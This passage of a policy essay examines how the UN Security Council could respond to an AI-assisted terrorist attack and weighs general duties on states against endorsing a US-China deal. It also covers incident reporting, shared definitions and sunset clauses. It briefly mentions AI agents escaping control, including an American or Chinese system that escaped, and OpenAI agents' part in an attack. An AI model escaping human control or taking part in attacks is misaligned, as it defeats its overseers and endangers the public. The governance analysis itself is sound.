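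The Council would also have no agreed account of AI's part in the attack. The UN Secretary-General can send experts to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, as he did for chemical weapons in Syria in 2013, but those experts have no established procedure for examining a model's records. Security Council Report explains that digital evidence is often spread across several jurisdictions, and that tracing an operation to one device may not reveal who ordered it. In the Paris example, the French police have the computers and the American company has the chat records. The Chinese developer may have nothing, because the group ran its model offline. In the first month, the other members would have to rely mainly on France, much as they relied on Spain in 2004.

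A resolution drafted quickly could easily omit safeguards against censorship and surveillance. A government with a duty to "prevent" dangerous uses of AI could make companies identify every user, store every conversation and report suspicious questions. Police might use these records to find a terrorist, but the records would also show who had asked about a banned religion or an opposition party. Guterres warned the Council in 2023 that AI could "enable new levels of authoritarian surveillance". Vague wording also puts free speech at risk. Security Council Report notes that some states use "information security" to cover online content that might influence public opinion. If a sponsor accepted that phrase to win a vote, those states could cite the Council when they censored criticism. One sentence limiting the duty to specified weapons, and another requiring respect for privacy and free expression,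 would reduce both risks.

The core duties would probably have no end date, like those in the 2001 and 2004 resolutions. This would be a worse mistake for AI because the technology changes so fast. A definition that fitted the frontier AI of 2026 might cover the software on an ordinary phone within a few years.

The resolution would place no real constraint on the states that host the leading AI developers, and this gap would be the hardest to fill later. The United States and China could veto it, so it would contain only duties they could meet with laws they already had or were willing to pass. If it set up the usual type of committee, they could also block criticism of themselves there. A small country with no AI industry might have to change its laws more than either of them.

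### General duties, or a deal between Washington and Beijing?

The Council could avoid some of these problems by endorsing an agreement that the United States and China had already made, as it endorsed the American-Russian deal on Syria's chemical weapons.

| | General duties on all states | Endorsement of a US-China deal |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | 193 governments, most with no frontier developer | Mainly the two host governments |
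| What the drafters need first | Definitions that all five permanent members can accept | A written agreement |
| Likely speed | Weeks or months after the incident | Days or weeks after the deal |
| Best suited to | Terrorist misuse | Loss of control, or a military accident between the two |
| Main weakness | Vague duties and little verification | Little say for other states, and no protection if the two fall out |

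The two governments have authority over most of the leading developers. They might also share technical details with each other that neither would give to a fifteen-member committee. A resolution could follow quickly, as one did over Syria.

But the Council needs a written agreement to endorse, and by late November 2026 there was little to endorse. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text on the new US-China incident channel defines an incident and who sits at each end. He suggests that an incident might be a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, also quoted in the article, thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. He adds that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other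 that it was not attacking.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The Council could not endorse the understanding without working out what "involved" means, and that would reopen the negotiation.

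Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, told reporters that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. A narrow deal after an attack is easier to imagine, because both governments already worry about biological weapons and AI agents that escape control.

Syria is also a poor model in one respect. The United States and Russia agreed on duties for a third country, but in an AI deal the United States and China would have to bind themselves. If they agreed only on duties for other countries, such as limits on who may buy chips or download weights, India, which has already complained about technology denial, would probably accuse them of using the Council to protect their lead in AI.

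After a terrorist attack, duties on all states are the better choice, because the next group could operate from any country. If an American or Chinese system escaped, a deal between Washington and Beijing would probably achieve more. The Council could also combine the two approaches by letting Washington and Beijing settle the definitions and then using them in a duty on all states. This would be a fairly small change, since the permanent members usually negotiate first anyway.

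### What could governments prepare?

Incident reporting is probably the easiest part to prepare, because a drafter could copy existing rules. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes one example, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. According to the paper, a consensus on rapid incident reporting is also emerging between China, the European Union and the United States.

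Governments would also need somewhere to send the reports. By October 2025 more than 120 countries had named contacts in a UN directory for serious cyber incidents, according to Security Council Report, and governments could extend the directory to AI. But a deadline only helps once a company knows something has happened, and OpenAI was slow to discover its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack.

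Shared definitions would help both the Council and the US-China channel. The Center on International Cooperation recommends clarifying how AI relates to determining threats to the peace under Article 39. Council members seem unlikely to agree on a general answer while Russia doubts that AI as a theme falls within the Council's mandate, but they might agree on one or two examples of such threats, such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

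*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight AI, proposes that existing international bodies, such as the UN BioRisk Working Group and the OPCW, develop common benchmarks for testing dangerous capabilities and help countries pool experts, data and emergency funds. The OPCW has already hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety. These bodies are a sensible place to start because governments already agree that they want to prevent chemical and biological attacks. However, this approach would do little to produce tests for loss of control.

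The Council could ask the UN's scientific panel in advance to produce a short technical account within two weeks of any serious incident, without assigning blame. Guterres describes the panel as a way to give all countries the same evidence. The United States and China would have to promise it access to company records beforehand. They might agree to a summary that their own officials had checked.

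The Council also now has an informal expert group on technology, peace and security, which met for the first time on 18 November 2026, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Security Council Report had recommended such a group and suggested that it draw on UN bodies, civil society groups and companies. The group could practise on an invented case like the Paris attack and find out which definitions its members can accept. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or worsen a war. He wants experts to do "this homework before paying a terrible price". His point applies equally to biological attacks.

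*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes more ambitious emergency protocols, under which countries would jointly suspend risky experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze flows of money. It takes the WHO's emergency committee as an example, but the WHO's travel advice on Ebola was not binding, and many countries went beyond it. A Council resolution could oblige states to follow an AI committee's recommendations for a limited time, although the current American government would almost certainly not agree to this before a crisis.

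A sponsor could also prepare draft wording. Security Council Report proposes an aide-memoire, a reference list of previously agreed Council wording on technology, and has compiled a preliminary version. Diplomats could take phrases from it.

At the other extreme, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a complete draft treaty that gives precedents for its articles. Its procedure for disputes comes largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention:

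1. A state that suspects a violation notifies the other state, and also informs the treaty's director-general and executive council.
2. If the two can't resolve the matter, the executive council can order a technical study and hold closed sessions.
3. If it finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or make the state give up AI hardware.
4. It can also refer the matter to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

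The United States would reject the treaty as a whole, but a sponsor could borrow its first two steps, which set out how to handle an unproven accusation. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 have nothing similar.

Review and sunset clauses need the least preparation, because a sponsor could write them in an afternoon. A resolution could make the ban on helping terrorists permanent, require a full review after two years, and let the technical definitions expire after three years unless the Council renewed them. If a permanent member vetoed renewal, the definitions would expire but the ban would remain in force.

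### Would a prepared text be too weak or out of date?

Governments might spend years preparing a text and end up with one as weak as the Council's 2024 statement on science. Security Council Report finds that members agree more easily on general language about technology than on practical steps. A weak text could also make it harder to get stronger wording into a crisis resolution, because opponents could insist on the phrases that everyone had already accepted.

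The failure to start treaty talks on autonomous weapons supports this concern. Global Issues reports that about 100 countries pushed for talks on a binding agreement in Geneva in November 2026, without success. *Architecture Without an Architect?* argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and that governments have no consensus on AI and little willingness to coordinate. If that is right, the permanent members will not accept a strong text until something terrible has happened.

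But a prepared text can help even if few governments have accepted it, as the convention on terrorist financing helped the drafters of resolution 1373. An AI text could also attract little interest for years and then save a sponsor several weeks.

Drafts by researchers would probably be less useful in a crisis than the financing convention was, because governments had negotiated the convention themselves but have not yet argued over wording about model weights or dangerous capabilities. A modest definition from the General Assembly would therefore probably save more time than a better one from a think tank.

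A prepared text could also become outdated as the technology changes. For this reason, Security Council Report advised against tying the Council's expert group too closely to particular technologies. Drafters could use the resolution to state the lasting purpose of keeping terrorists from using AI to make weapons of mass destruction, and put thresholds and tests in an annex that a committee updates. But if the committee worked by consensus, one member could keep an obsolete threshold in force. The scientific panel could update the annex faster, but governments would then have to accept duties that might change without their consent. The United States and China would have the most to lose from such changes, so they would be among the least likely to agree.
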